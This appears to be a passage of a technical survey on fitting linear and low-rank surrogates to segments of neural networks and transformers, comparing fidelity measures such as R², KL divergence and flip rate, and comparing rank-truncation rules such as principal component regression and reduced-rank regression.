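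How good a surrogate appears also depends on the measure of performance. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) replaced runs of layers in language models with a fitted linear map. Penalising large entries in the map improved accuracy on benchmarks but raised perplexity. On any measure, a baseline that severely degrades the network's performance is a weak test, because almost every surrogate looks good beside it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a score of 98.2% relative to setting the activation to zero, but favours a stricter measure based on how much pretraining compute a model with the same loss would need.

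### Why the size of an activation error settles little

Let $y$ be the activation that the original segment produces and $y+e$ the surrogate's version. The readout $g$, meaning the layers after the segment, turns either one into scores for the possible answers. For a small error,

$$g(y+e)\approx g(y)+Je,$$

where $J$ is the readout's Jacobian at $y$. The effect depends on the direction of $e$ as well as its length. If $J=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$, the error $(0.1,\,0)$ shifts the scores by 1. The error $(0,\,1)$ is ten times as long and shifts them by 0.1. R² depends only on the lengths, so it would rank these two errors the wrong way round.

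Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, carry the expansion through to the output distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,e^{\top}J^{\top}\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\bigr)Je.$$

The right-hand side is half the variance of the score changes $Je$, with each answer weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every score therefore has no effect, and changing the score of a very improbable answer has almost none.

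In the MNIST network, the readout is a single affine map from 20 numbers to 10 scores, so the expansion of $g$ is exact. The map's linear part sends at least 10 independent directions to zero. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, so errors of any size along at least 11 independent directions have no effect on them.

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on language models by adding random vectors to the outputs of feed-forward blocks. The length of the added vector correlated only weakly with the resulting change in loss. The first-order estimate from the gradient of the loss generally correlated better, especially for small vectors and in later layers. The effect of a vector could vary by up to three orders of magnitude with its direction.

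Bernas and colleagues showed that activation error and output error can differ widely. They decomposed the activations of seven language models into components, then replaced each activation with a weighted selection of its components. When they chose the weights to reproduce the activation, the typical error was 21.5% of the activation's variance, and the KL divergence was 0.9% of the model's original loss. When they chose the weights to preserve the output, the activation error rose to 95.9%, equivalent to an R² of about 0.04, but the KL divergence was still only 2.0% of the loss. Accuracy fell by 0.80 points, compared with 0.37 when the weights were chosen to reproduce the activation. This is a favourable case, because choosing weights to preserve the output could confine the errors to directions that the readout ignores. A least-squares fit minimises the size of the error without regard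 to its effect on the output, so it may leave a small error in a sensitive direction. In one language-model block, Whipp found an R² of 0.96 but a 76-point rise in perplexity.

The expansion holds only for small errors. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) gradually increased the length of several autoencoders' reconstruction errors. The KL divergence typically stayed flat at first and then climbed. For autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. A surrogate for a strongly nonlinear segment may make errors too large to fall in that flat range, so its effect on the output has to be measured by running the network with the surrogate in place.

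Error size is still useful for comparing surrogates of the same kind. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that squared error and KL divergence followed a clean power law when only the autoencoder's size varied.

### Activation error and accuracy in the MNIST network

The five surrogates of Sugishita and colleagues fit that pattern, because a smaller activation error always came with higher accuracy. But the gains became very unequal:

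| Dictionary | Average activation error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monomials up to degree 1 | 6.62 | 79.71% |
| Monomials up to degree 2 | 3.23 | 93.54% |
| 231 radial basis functions | 2.38 | 94.69% |
| Monomials up to degree 3 | 2.00 | 95.67% |
| 1,771 radial basis functions | 1.32 | 96.01% |

Halving the error from 6.62 to 3.23 added almost 14 points of accuracy. Cutting it by a third, from 2.00 to 1.32, added only 0.34 points. As the experimenters gradually added radial basis functions, accuracy levelled off while the activation error was still falling.

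They also plotted the 20 predicted numbers for four images that the network with the surrogate classified correctly. For two images the predictions were close to the true activations, but for the other two several numbers were clearly wrong. Their explanation is that only the largest of the ten outputs counts. If the original network's top score belongs to digit $k$, and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the readout's weights for digits $k$ and $j$, then the error $e$ puts $j$ ahead of $k$ only if

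$$(w_j-w_k)^{\top}e>s_k-s_j,$$

where $s_k-s_j$ is the original lead. A clearly written digit with a large lead can survive a poor prediction of the activation.

Accuracy also does not distinguish good surrogates from better ones once it is near the original's 95.62%, because it has little room left to rise. The activation errors are hard to judge because they are in raw units. Without the variance of the true activations, we cannot convert an error of 1.32 to an R². A flip rate would have shown directly how many decisions the replacement changed.

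KL divergence does not convert directly into that count. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, explains that a small change of size $\epsilon$ in the scores changes the top answer's lead in proportion to $\epsilon$, while KL divergence grows with $\epsilon^2$. The flip rate should therefore grow roughly as the square root of the divergence, so halving the divergence removes only about 30% of the flips. Across 802 compressed or perturbed versions of 19 models, this relationship held well within each pairing of model and text collection, but the conversion factor varied fourfold between pairings. Total variation, $\frac12\sum_v|p(v)-q(v)|$, was a better guide to the flip rate, which was typically 1.05 times the total variation, with no fitted constant.

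### A faithful copy can be wrong, and an unfaithful one right

A faithful surrogate reproduces the original network's mistakes. If the original classifies 60% of images correctly, a perfectly faithful surrogate does too, and a surrogate that scores 90% must classify at least 30% of them differently. A surrogate's low task accuracy is evidence of infidelity only to the extent that it differs from the original's accuracy.

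Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured agreement with a network separately from agreement with the true values. The study treated the whole network as the segment and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. Fidelity here is the R² of the surrogate's predictions against the network's. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, fidelity was 0.92, and the network predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.87. Although the surrogate matched the network closely, it predicted the true costs with an R² of only 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted to them directly.

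The gap between 0.78 and 0.67 is surprisingly large, though. If a network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear fit to the network would be the same as the best linear fit to the data. The two differ only if the network's errors contain a part that is linear in the inputs. If the fits were exact and all scores came from the same data, that part would account for 0.11 of the variance in costs, out of a total network error of 0.13. Training should have removed most of such an error, so an inexact surrogate fit or differences between training and test data probably explain some of the gap.

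Eshbaugh's second dataset, on California house prices, separates fidelity from accuracy more clearly. The network learned only from homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution. On test homes from that range, fidelity was about 0.65, and the surrogate's root-mean-square error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's. Among the 10% of homes with the highest incomes, fidelity was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower than the network's. The surrogate became the better predictor there because the network's own error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927.

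Among the 10% with the lowest incomes, fidelity fell to 0.289, which Eshbaugh attributes to the network's strongly nonlinear behaviour in that group. The R² baseline may also contribute, because the same absolute disagreement produces a lower score if the network's predictions vary less within the group. A fidelity score applies to the inputs it was measured on and may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

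Even when distance from the original model is measured on the output, it does not determine task performance. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from the language model Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL divergence on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate, the share of decisions that changed. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

### Agreement on answers, reasons and mechanisms

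All the measures so far compare two networks on the same unchanged inputs, but networks that agree on those inputs may still respond differently when the input changes. For example, the affine fit to a single ReLU had an R² of 0.8, but a small increase in a negative input changes the fit's output and leaves the ReLU's output at zero.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of agreement. Prediction fidelity compares outputs. Attribution fidelity compares how the outputs change when the experimenter removes part of the input. Mechanistic fidelity compares how the internal activations change after the same removal. The surrogates in the paper are separate language models standing in for one another, rather than replacements fitted to part of a network, but the distinction applies to both.

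They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and deleted one sentence at a time. They measured fidelity by $r^2$, the squared correlation between two models' scores, which is more lenient than R² because it ignores differences in scale and offset. For the median pair of models, prediction fidelity was 0.718 and attribution fidelity was 0.451. When they deleted single words instead, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Much of the agreement on predictions came from choosing the same answer. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among questions whose correct answer was no, they were 0.407 and 0.429.

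The internal comparison shows the $Je$ argument in its simplest form. The models' preference for yes over no is the dot product $z\cdot v$ of the last activation $z$ and a fixed readout direction $v$, so a change $\Delta z$ alters the preference by $\Delta z\cdot v$. A change at right angles to $v$ has no effect, however large it is. Between open models, the sizes of $\Delta z$ agreed well, with a median $r^2$ of 0.843, but the alignment of $\Delta z$ with $v$ agreed poorly, with a median of 0.201. The same sentences can therefore disturb the activations of two models but change their yes/no preferences differently.

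An experimenter can test a segment surrogate by changing an input and checking whether the answer changes as it does in the original network. Mechanistic comparison inside the segment is more limited, because the four MNIST layers produce three intermediate activations before their output, and the single matrix that replaces them has no counterpart to any of these.

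## How linear trained transformer segments are, and on which inputs

Suppose that the input to a single ReLU follows a standard normal distribution. For normal inputs, the slope of the best affine fit equals the average derivative, which is 1/2 here because half of the inputs are positive. The fit therefore accounts for a variance of 1/4. The output's total variance is $1/2-1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.341, so

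$$R^2=\frac{1/4}{1/2-1/(2\pi)}\approx0.73.$$

If the mean of the input is raised to 2 and its variance stays at 1, about 98% of the inputs are positive. The ReLU is exactly linear on those inputs, and R² rises to 0.995. With a mean of −2, R² is only 0.09. The function is the same in each case, so how linear it is depends on the distribution of its inputs.

The results for means of 2 and −2 are related, because

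$$\max\{0,x\}=x+\max\{0,-x\}.$$

Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a ReLU whose input has a mean of 2 equals a copy of that input plus a ReLU whose input has a mean of −2. The first ReLU has an R² of 0.995, and the second has an R² of 0.09. The best affine fit misses the same amount of variance in both, 0.0052, but the copy raises the total variance from 0.0057 to 0.96. A transformer layer also copies its input and adds an update. Much of the disagreement about how linear transformers are arises because some studies include the copy when they measure linearity and others don't.

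Adding a squared term to a linear approximation of the ReLU improves the fit considerably. For standard normal inputs, the coefficients in *Rate of Convergence of Polynomial Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2021) imply an R² of 0.97 for the best quadratic. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives such fits for networks with one hidden layer, the form of a feed-forward block, but assumes the inputs follow a Gaussian mixture. For trained transformers, researchers measure linearity on recorded activations instead of assuming an input distribution.

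### Thirty-six feed-forward blocks

Whipp fitted an exact affine map to every feed-forward block of three small language models, each with 12 blocks and activations of 768 numbers. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m use GELU, while llama-160m uses SwiGLU, which multiplies two transformed versions of the input. The table gives R² on held-out Wikipedia text, with blocks numbered from 0.

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
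|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The scores change with depth differently in different models. GPT-2 is most linear near the start and least linear in the middle, while Pythia, with the same width and activation function, becomes more linear towards the end. This comparison depends on using the exact solution, because stopping gradient descent too early would have placed GPT-2's block 1 among the most nonlinear blocks.

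Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles. The profiles correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with those from Wikipedia, and the average change in R² was 0.03 to 0.07. Individual scores are less certain than the profiles. GPT-2's block 10, for example, has an R² of 0.67 in the table, 0.74 in a run with about twice as many tokens, and an average of 0.43 in cross-validation.

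A block can have a high overall R² without most of its output being linear. In GPT-2's block 2, the overall R² of 0.996 comes from a single dominant direction, and the median output coordinate has an R² of 0.16. Pythia's block 0 has a lower overall R², 0.92, but its median is 0.89.

To find out what the affine map misses, Whipp added a term built from products of input coordinates, limited to rank 16. The term raised R² by less than 0.01 in the median block and by 0.13 at most, and the gain was unrelated to how much the affine map had missed. Adding squares and pairwise products closed most of the accuracy gap in the MNIST network of Sugishita and colleagues, but their dictionary contained every such product of 20 coordinates. A rank-16 term covers only a small part of the possible products of 768 coordinates, so Whipp's result rules out only a simple second-order correction.

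### What a swap costs

R² is a poor guide to what happens when the map goes into the model. These are the swap costs that Whipp reports for individual blocks:

| Model and block | R² | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160m, block 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
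| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.47 | 19 |
| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

The unmodified llama-160m has a perplexity of about 41, and replacing its block 0 with the affine map raised this by 76 points. Adding the product term to the map cut the rise to 43 points, although R² increased by only 0.002. The small part of the output that the affine map misses therefore includes something the later layers depend on.

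Two blocks of a larger model, TinyLlama-1.1B, show the opposite combination. The linear maps fitted to them had an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07, yet replacing either block with its map raised perplexity by just 2.9 to 5.1 points, from a base of 19.8. A map with such a low R² outputs little more than a constant. The small increase therefore suggests that the model doesn't need most of what the block computes on this text, and it is not evidence that the block is linear.

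The same caution applies to Balogh, who measured only how much replacing a block with a linear map worsened predictions, in six GPT-2 and Pythia models. Balogh fitted the maps to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, with slight regularisation. The table shows how much replacing one feed-forward block raised perplexity.

| Model | Cheapest block | Most expensive block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
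| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

Balogh tested only five or six blocks in each of the three smaller Pythia models. Balogh concludes that most feed-forward computation is nearly linear. But replacing a block with a linear map could also do little harm because the block contributes little to the prediction. Deleting each block, or replacing it with its average output, would show which explanation is right.

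Balogh and Whipp both tested Pythia-160m. For block 2, Balogh's 117.9% is about 53 points, close to Whipp's 56. For block 0, Balogh's 16.9% is about 8 points, but Whipp found 52. The two fits used different amounts of text and different regularisation, so at least some of these results depend heavily on the procedure.

Whipp and Balogh also explain the contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia differently. Whipp concludes that linearity comes from training rather than architecture, since the two models have the same size and activation function. Balogh suspects the architecture, because Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel and encodes positions differently. Comparing these two models cannot show which explanation is right, because they differ in both training and design.

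There is better evidence that training matters. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* found that linearity gradually fell during pretraining and rose during fine-tuning, even though the models' design stayed fixed. In vision transformers, Cannistraci and colleagues replaced one whole layer at a time with a linear map. Replacing early layers did the most damage in DeiT models, while the middle layers were the easiest to replace in the original ViT models, which have essentially the same design but a different training recipe. Both patterns held across two image datasets.

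### Which inputs need the nonlinear block

The average increase in loss hides large differences between tokens. For each token, Balogh computed $\delta$, the loss with the linear map minus the loss with the original block. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median $\delta$ was 0.003, but one token in twenty had a $\delta$ of 0.45 or more. An increase of 0.45 cuts the probability of the correct token to 64% of its former value. These tokens alone add at least 0.0225 to the average loss. That is about the whole increase from replacing the block, so the increases and decreases on all other tokens must roughly cancel out.

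Balogh then trained a gate to choose between the linear map and the full block for each token. The gate is a logistic regression with $d+1$ parameters, applied to the activation entering the block. It poorly separated the half of the tokens with the smaller $\delta$ from the rest. Given one token from each half, it ranked them correctly 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even so, the gates sent 25% to 56% of the tokens to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. This is only weak evidence that the gates learned which tokens to send, because a random choice might do about as well. If replacing a block for every token raises perplexity by 2%, replacing it for a random 40% of tokens should raise it by about 0.8%. Perplexity fell below the original model's in 4 of 23 layers, which is better evidence, though the largest drop was only 0.10%.

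The need for nonlinearity depends more on the context than on the word. The gate's apparent separation of function words such as "the" from content words did not hold up on new text. Balogh listed 221 tokens with a high average $\delta$ in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that occurred often enough in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still had a high average there, and 40 did better with the linear map. The correlation between tokens' averages in the two sets was 0.04. A gate given only what the context had added to a token's activation did almost as well as one given the whole activation.

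How well a fitted map works also depends on the kind of text. When Balogh replaced four middle blocks of GPT-2 Medium with maps fitted to Wikipedia, perplexity rose by 17.9% on Wikipedia and by 36.7% on fiction. The profiles in Whipp's survey were stable across kinds of text, but Whipp fitted new maps for each kind. These results are compatible because a block can be equally linear on two kinds of text and still need a different map for each. Shopkhoev and colleagues likewise got higher accuracy on a task when they fitted their map to data from that task instead of general instructions.

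Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, restrict the inputs further. Within a given context, their linear model with a 32-dimensional state predicts how the output of GPT-2 Large shifts when they add a vector at any layer. The agreement is nearly perfect and improves with model size across the GPT-2 family. Like a Jacobian, the linear model describes responses to changes around particular inputs, so the result does not imply that one linear map would work for all contexts.

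### The update or the whole state

Many studies score whole layers instead of feed-forward blocks. Let $u$ be a layer's update, so that its output is $y=x+u$. If $W$ is the best linear map from $x$ to $u$, then $I+W$ is the best one from $x$ to $y$, and both leave exactly the same errors. The scores differ only in the variance used for comparison:

$$1-R^2_y=(1-R^2_u)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

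If the update's variance is 2% of the output's and a linear map accounts for half of the update's variance, then $R^2_u$ is 0.5 and $R^2_y$ is 0.99.

| Study | What the map predicts | Reported R² |
|---|---|---|
| Whipp | Output of the feed-forward block | 0.22 to 0.996 |
| *Variance Is Not Importance* | Update of the whole layer | About 0.95 in GPT-2, 0.17 to 0.93 in Mistral 7B |
| *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* | Whole state after the layer | About 0.99 |
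| Kayal and Dashti (2026), *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* | Whole state after each layer, with one map for all layers | About 0.99 away from the first and last layers |

The idea that transformers are almost linear owes much to *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. Its linearity score is the R² of the best linear map between centred states, computed on the same data used to fit the map. The paper attributes its high scores partly to the small size of the updates. The scores fall when the input is subtracted from the output. The paper also reports that a few tokens in some layers have much larger errors than the rest, as in Balogh's later measurements.

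Kayal and Dashti applied DMD to a model's layers, treating each layer as a time step. They used 100 exam questions on each of 57 subjects with Qwen2.5-3B, a 36-layer language model, and fitted one rank-100 operator per subject to all the layer transitions. Given the true state at one layer, the operator predicts the next layer's state with an average error of 18.4% of that state's length. Its R² is about 0.99 between the third and thirty-third layers.

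On five of the subjects they compared the operator with copying the input unchanged. The average error was 0.245 for copying and 0.190 for the operator. Squaring these averages gives a rough estimate that the operator removed only about 40% of the squared error that copying leaves, which suggests that it predicts well under half of the update on average. Kayal and Dashti cite *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* as independent support for their 0.99, but both scores include the copied input as well as the update.

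The R² for the step from the token embeddings to the first layer's output was −0.04, and Kayal and Dashti call this step strongly nonlinear. But they fitted one operator to all 36 transitions, so the poor score may only mean that this layer does something different from the others. Fitting a separate linear map to this step would have tested its linearity. Kayal and Dashti also report that a nonlinear kernel version of DMD did worse than the linear one. Its lowest error was 0.64, well above the 0.245 from copying the input, so the kernel method fitted badly and the comparison doesn't rule out that nonlinear terms would help.

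The conflict over GPT-2 is harder to resolve. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports an R² of about 0.95 for every layer's update, while Whipp reports values as low as 0.22 for feed-forward blocks. The update should be harder to predict than the feed-forward output, because it includes attention, which uses other positions that the map does not receive as input. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. *Variance Is Not Importance* divides the error by the update's total squared length instead of its variance, so correctly predicting a constant part of the update raises the score. It also appears to compute R² on the text used for fitting.

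Scoring the fit on the same text used to produce it matters most for Mistral 7B, where the fit used 8,192 tokens and each activation has 4,096 coordinates. At that ratio, ordinary least squares would reach an R² of about 0.5 even if the outputs were pure noise, though the regularisation in the fit lowers that figure by an unknown amount. The scores of 0.45, 0.58 and 0.64 for layers 5, 15 and 25 are therefore weak evidence that these layers are even partly linear.

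The result for the last layer is more reliable because it comes from held-out text, where replacing the layer with the linear map worsened the score by 1.71 points from a base of about 11.3. Deleting only the layer's feed-forward block worsened it by 3.05 points, so the map does reproduce some of the layer's useful computation.

Researchers have also applied depth-wise DMD to vision transformers. Kayal and Dashti report that Aswani and Jabari, in *Dynamic mode decomposition along depth in vision transformers* (2026), use it to compress the model by replacing runs of layers with a low-rank linear operator. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (2025), use it to describe how the states of the image model DINOv2 change across layers. They averaged the activations of each type of token at every layer, scaled each average to length 1 and fitted an operator of rank 10.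 Its eigenvalues lie just inside the unit circle, mostly near 1.

Jacobs and colleagues interpret this as a slow contraction towards a fixed direction. A residual connection alone would also produce eigenvalues near 1, because copying the state unchanged gives eigenvalues of exactly 1. The fit also doesn't test linearity. It has only one snapshot pair per layer, so there are far fewer pairs than coordinates, and by the theorem of Tu and colleagues a full-rank operator would fit linearly independent snapshots exactly.

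### Replacing several layers

All the R² values so far come from giving a map the true activations of the original network. If several layers in a row have surrogates, each one receives the previous one's output instead. Let $e_n$ be the difference between the surrogate state and the true state $x_n$ on entering layer $n$, and let $r_n$ be the error that the layer's own map would make on the true state. If the map for the update has the matrix $W_n$, then

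$$e_{n+1}=(I+W_n)\,e_n+r_n.$$

The identity matrix in this formula comes from the residual connection, which carries earlier errors forward while each layer adds its own. An R² of 0.99 corresponds to an error of about 10% of the state's length. If 30 layers each added an independent error of that size, and the maps neither amplified nor reduced earlier errors, the total would be about $\sqrt{30}\times10\%$, or 55%.

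Refitting each map to the activations that reach it can correct some of the error from earlier replacements, but those activations may be harder to fit. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that replacing five layers in sequence raised perplexity by 151, while R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the course of the replacements. The paper attributes this to both accumulated errors and the shift in the activations that reach later layers.

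Cannistraci and colleagues provide a comparison with deletion. They fitted their maps on 500 images and trained a new linear classifier on the modified network's output each time. For DINO-B, a version of DINOv2, accuracy on ImageNet was as follows, with layers numbered from 0:

| Layers replaced | Deleted | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.52% | 74.52% |
| 1 | 65.47% | 73.43% |
| 6 | 28.84% | 73.01% |
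| 1 and 3 | 13.28% | 70.82% |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 6.98% | 61.02% |
| 1 to 4, with a single map | 3.58% | 27.70% |

Layer 6 is the best example in these studies of a whole layer that matters and is largely linear. Deleting it lowers accuracy by 46 points, while replacing it with a linear map lowers accuracy by only 1.5. Replacing several layers together lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the separate losses. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, replacing layer 1 reduced accuracy by 0.82 points and replacing layer 3 reduced it by 1.40, but replacing both reduced it by 3.28.

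Balogh's language-model results follow the same pattern. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of feed-forward blocks 4 to 15 raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. Replacing all twelve raised it by 246%, whereas compounding the individual increases would give at most about 34%.

Further training can repair much of the damage. When Balogh replaced the blocks one at a time and briefly trained the rest of the network after each step, perplexity after five replacements was the same as at the start. But the starting model had not received this extra training, so the result does not show that the replacements did no harm. In a longer experiment with four blocks replaced, training reduced perplexity by up to 13.5% compared with the original model. The same amount of training with all blocks intact reduced it by 14.8%, which counts against Balogh's argument that the nonlinear blocks had been harmful. Only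 a version with gates that mixed the linear and nonlinear paths did better, at 17.3%.

*SHIFT-LLM* (2026) fits a separate affine correction wherever it removes a layer, to limit the damage without training. Each correction takes the whole state as its input, whereas Shopkhoev and colleagues apply one map to the output of the preceding feed-forward block. The separate corrections gave higher average accuracy than the single map in every combination of model and removal method that the paper tested. In one combination, which used the language model Vicuna-7B, both methods did worse than deleting the layers without fitting any map.

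Jacobs and colleagues show that accuracy on single steps does not guarantee accuracy when the steps are run in sequence. They replaced the 12 layers of a DINOv2 model with three nonlinear blocks, each applied several times. When they trained these blocks only to predict each layer's output from the true previous state, the network classified 3.9% of ImageNet images correctly. Also training the blocks to work from their own earlier outputs raised this to 72.7%. Further refinements raised it to 83.0%, compared with 84.5% for the original model.

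## Three ways to cut a fitted map down to a few directions

Most of the linear maps in these transformer experiments had full rank. To reduce a map to rank $k$, one has to choose which directions to keep. Three common rules rank directions by the variance of the inputs, by the singular values of the fitted matrix, or by the variance of the fitted outputs. The rules are easy to confuse because all three use an SVD, but each decomposes a different matrix.

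Suppose a segment is exactly linear, with matrix $W=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,1,\,3)$, and its three inputs are independent with variances 400, 100 and 1. Multiplying an input by $w$ multiplies its variance by $w^2$, so the outputs have variances 4, 100 and 9, for a total of 113.

| What the rule ranks by | Values for directions 1, 2, 3 | Kept at rank one | Output variance retained | Retained at rank two |
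|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input variance | 400, 100, 1 | Direction 1 | 3.5% | 92.0% |
| Singular values of $W$ | 0.1, 1, 3 | Direction 3 | 8.0% | 96.5% |
| Variance of fitted outputs | 4, 100, 9 | Direction 2 | 88.5% | 96.5% |

At rank one, each rule keeps a different direction, so the same segment looks almost impossible to shorten under two of the rules and easy to shorten under the third.

### Truncating the inputs

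Write the centred inputs as $X=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ and let $U_k$ hold the first $k$ columns of $U$, the directions in which the inputs vary most. Replacing $X$ by its best rank-$k$ approximation $X_k$ and then fitting the outputs gives

$$W_{\text{in}}=YX_k^{+}=WU_kU_k^{\top}.$$

Statisticians call this principal component regression. DMD with a target rank starts the same way. The algorithm in *Dynamic mode decomposition for compressive system identification* (2017) truncates the SVD of the input data before computing the operator. Standard DMD also expresses the outputs in the same $k$ directions.

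The chosen directions minimise $\lVert X-X_k\rVert_F$, the error in reconstructing the inputs, and do not depend on the outputs. This is reasonable for a fluid flow in a steady regime, where each output is the next input and both have the same covariance, so a direction with little variance in the inputs also has little in the outputs. This need not hold for a network segment, whose inputs and outputs come from different layers. The rule does help with noisy data, because least squares estimates a direction's coefficient poorly if the inputs hardly vary along it, and the rule drops those directions first.

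Kayal and Dashti truncate this way after a step they call whitening, which replaces each singular value of the data with its square root. This preserves the order of the singular values, so their rank-100 operators still keep the 100 directions in which the states are largest. Complete whitening would give every direction the same variance and leave nothing to rank.

### Truncating the fitted matrix

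Sugishita and colleagues fit the full map first and then keep the leading terms of its own SVD. By the theorem of Eckart and Young, this minimises $\lVert W-A\rVert_F$ over all matrices $A$ of rank $k$. The predictions of the two maps differ by a different amount. If $C=XX^{\top}/M$ is the covariance of the $M$ recorded inputs, the mean squared difference is

$$\frac1M\lVert (W-A)X\rVert_F^2=\mathrm{tr}\bigl[(W-A)\,C\,(W-A)^{\top}\bigr].$$

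This equals $\lVert W-A\rVert_F^2$ if $C$ is the identity, meaning the inputs are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Truncating the matrix is therefore the best choice for such inputs. In the example, truncation keeps direction 3 because $W$ multiplies that input by 3, even though the input hardly varies.

### Truncating the fitted outputs

Reduced-rank regression minimises the prediction error itself, $\lVert Y-AX\rVert_F^2$, over all maps of rank $k$. The rank constraint makes this look like a hard problem, but two observations solve it. First, the residuals of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, so the error splits into two parts:

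$$\lVert Y-AX\rVert_F^2=\lVert Y-WX\rVert_F^2+\lVert WX-AX\rVert_F^2.$$

The first part is the error of the full-rank map and does not depend on $A$. Second, $AX$ has rank at most $k$, so Eckart and Young's theorem gives the smallest possible value of the second part: the sum of the squared singular values of the fitted outputs $WX$ beyond the $k$th. If $Q_k$ holds the first $k$ left singular vectors of $WX$, the map

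$$W_{\text{out}}=Q_kQ_k^{\top}W$$

reaches that minimum. In words, one fits the full map and then projects its outputs onto the $k$ directions in which they vary most.

Izenman (1975) named the method in *Reduced-rank regression for the multivariate linear model* and related the choice of rank to the choice of how many principal components to keep. The formula reached the DMD literature much later, when Héas and Herzet derived it in *Low-Rank Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2016). They report in *State-Of-The-Art Algorithms For Low-Rank Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2021) that several earlier papers had treated the problem as intractable.

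They also measured how much accuracy the simpler rule loses. In one test they simulated convection in a heated fluid, using a linear version of the equations with 1,024 numbers per state. They recorded 50 snapshot pairs from starting states that spanned only ten dimensions. The error of reduced-rank regression vanished at rank 10. Truncating the SVD of the full fit left a substantial error that vanished only at rank 50, the number of snapshot pairs, so this method would have overestimated the number of directions by a factor of five. With random matrices, the loss of accuracy was moderate.

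In *Learning Dynamical Systems via Koopman Operator Regression in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2022), Kostic, Maurer and colleagues compared reduced-rank regression with principal component regression, which truncates the inputs. Their test system computes $4x(1-x)$, adds noise and keeps the fractional part. They used a Gaussian kernel, which acts as an infinitely large dictionary, and fitted rank-3 operators to 10,000 data points. Averaged over 100 training sets, the error on unseen points was 0.18 for principal component regression and 0.13 for reduced-rank regression. A fit with no limit on the rank also had an error of 0.13, so limiting the rank to 3 did not measurably increase the error when the method chose directions by their effect on the predictions.

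Programs that compress language models often reach the same solution by whitening. *SVD-LLM* (2024) applies the same algebra to a model's own weight matrices instead of fitted surrogates. The method takes a matrix $S$ with $SS^{\top}=C$, computes the SVD of $WS$, keeps $k$ terms and multiplies the result by $S^{-1}$. In the example, $S=\mathrm{diag}(20,\,10,\,1)$, so $WS=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,10,\,3)$. The squared singular values are the output variances 4, 100 and 9, so truncation now keeps direction 2. If the inputs barely vary in some directions, $S^{-1}$ becomes unstable, so *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) first adds a small multiple of the identity to $C$.

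### When the rules agree

If the inputs are white, so that $C$ is a multiple of the identity, truncating the matrix and truncating the fitted outputs give the same map. Input truncation is then arbitrary, because all directions have equal variance. If instead $W$ is a rotation times a constant, truncating the matrix is arbitrary because all its singular values are equal, while truncating the inputs and truncating the fitted outputs give the same map.

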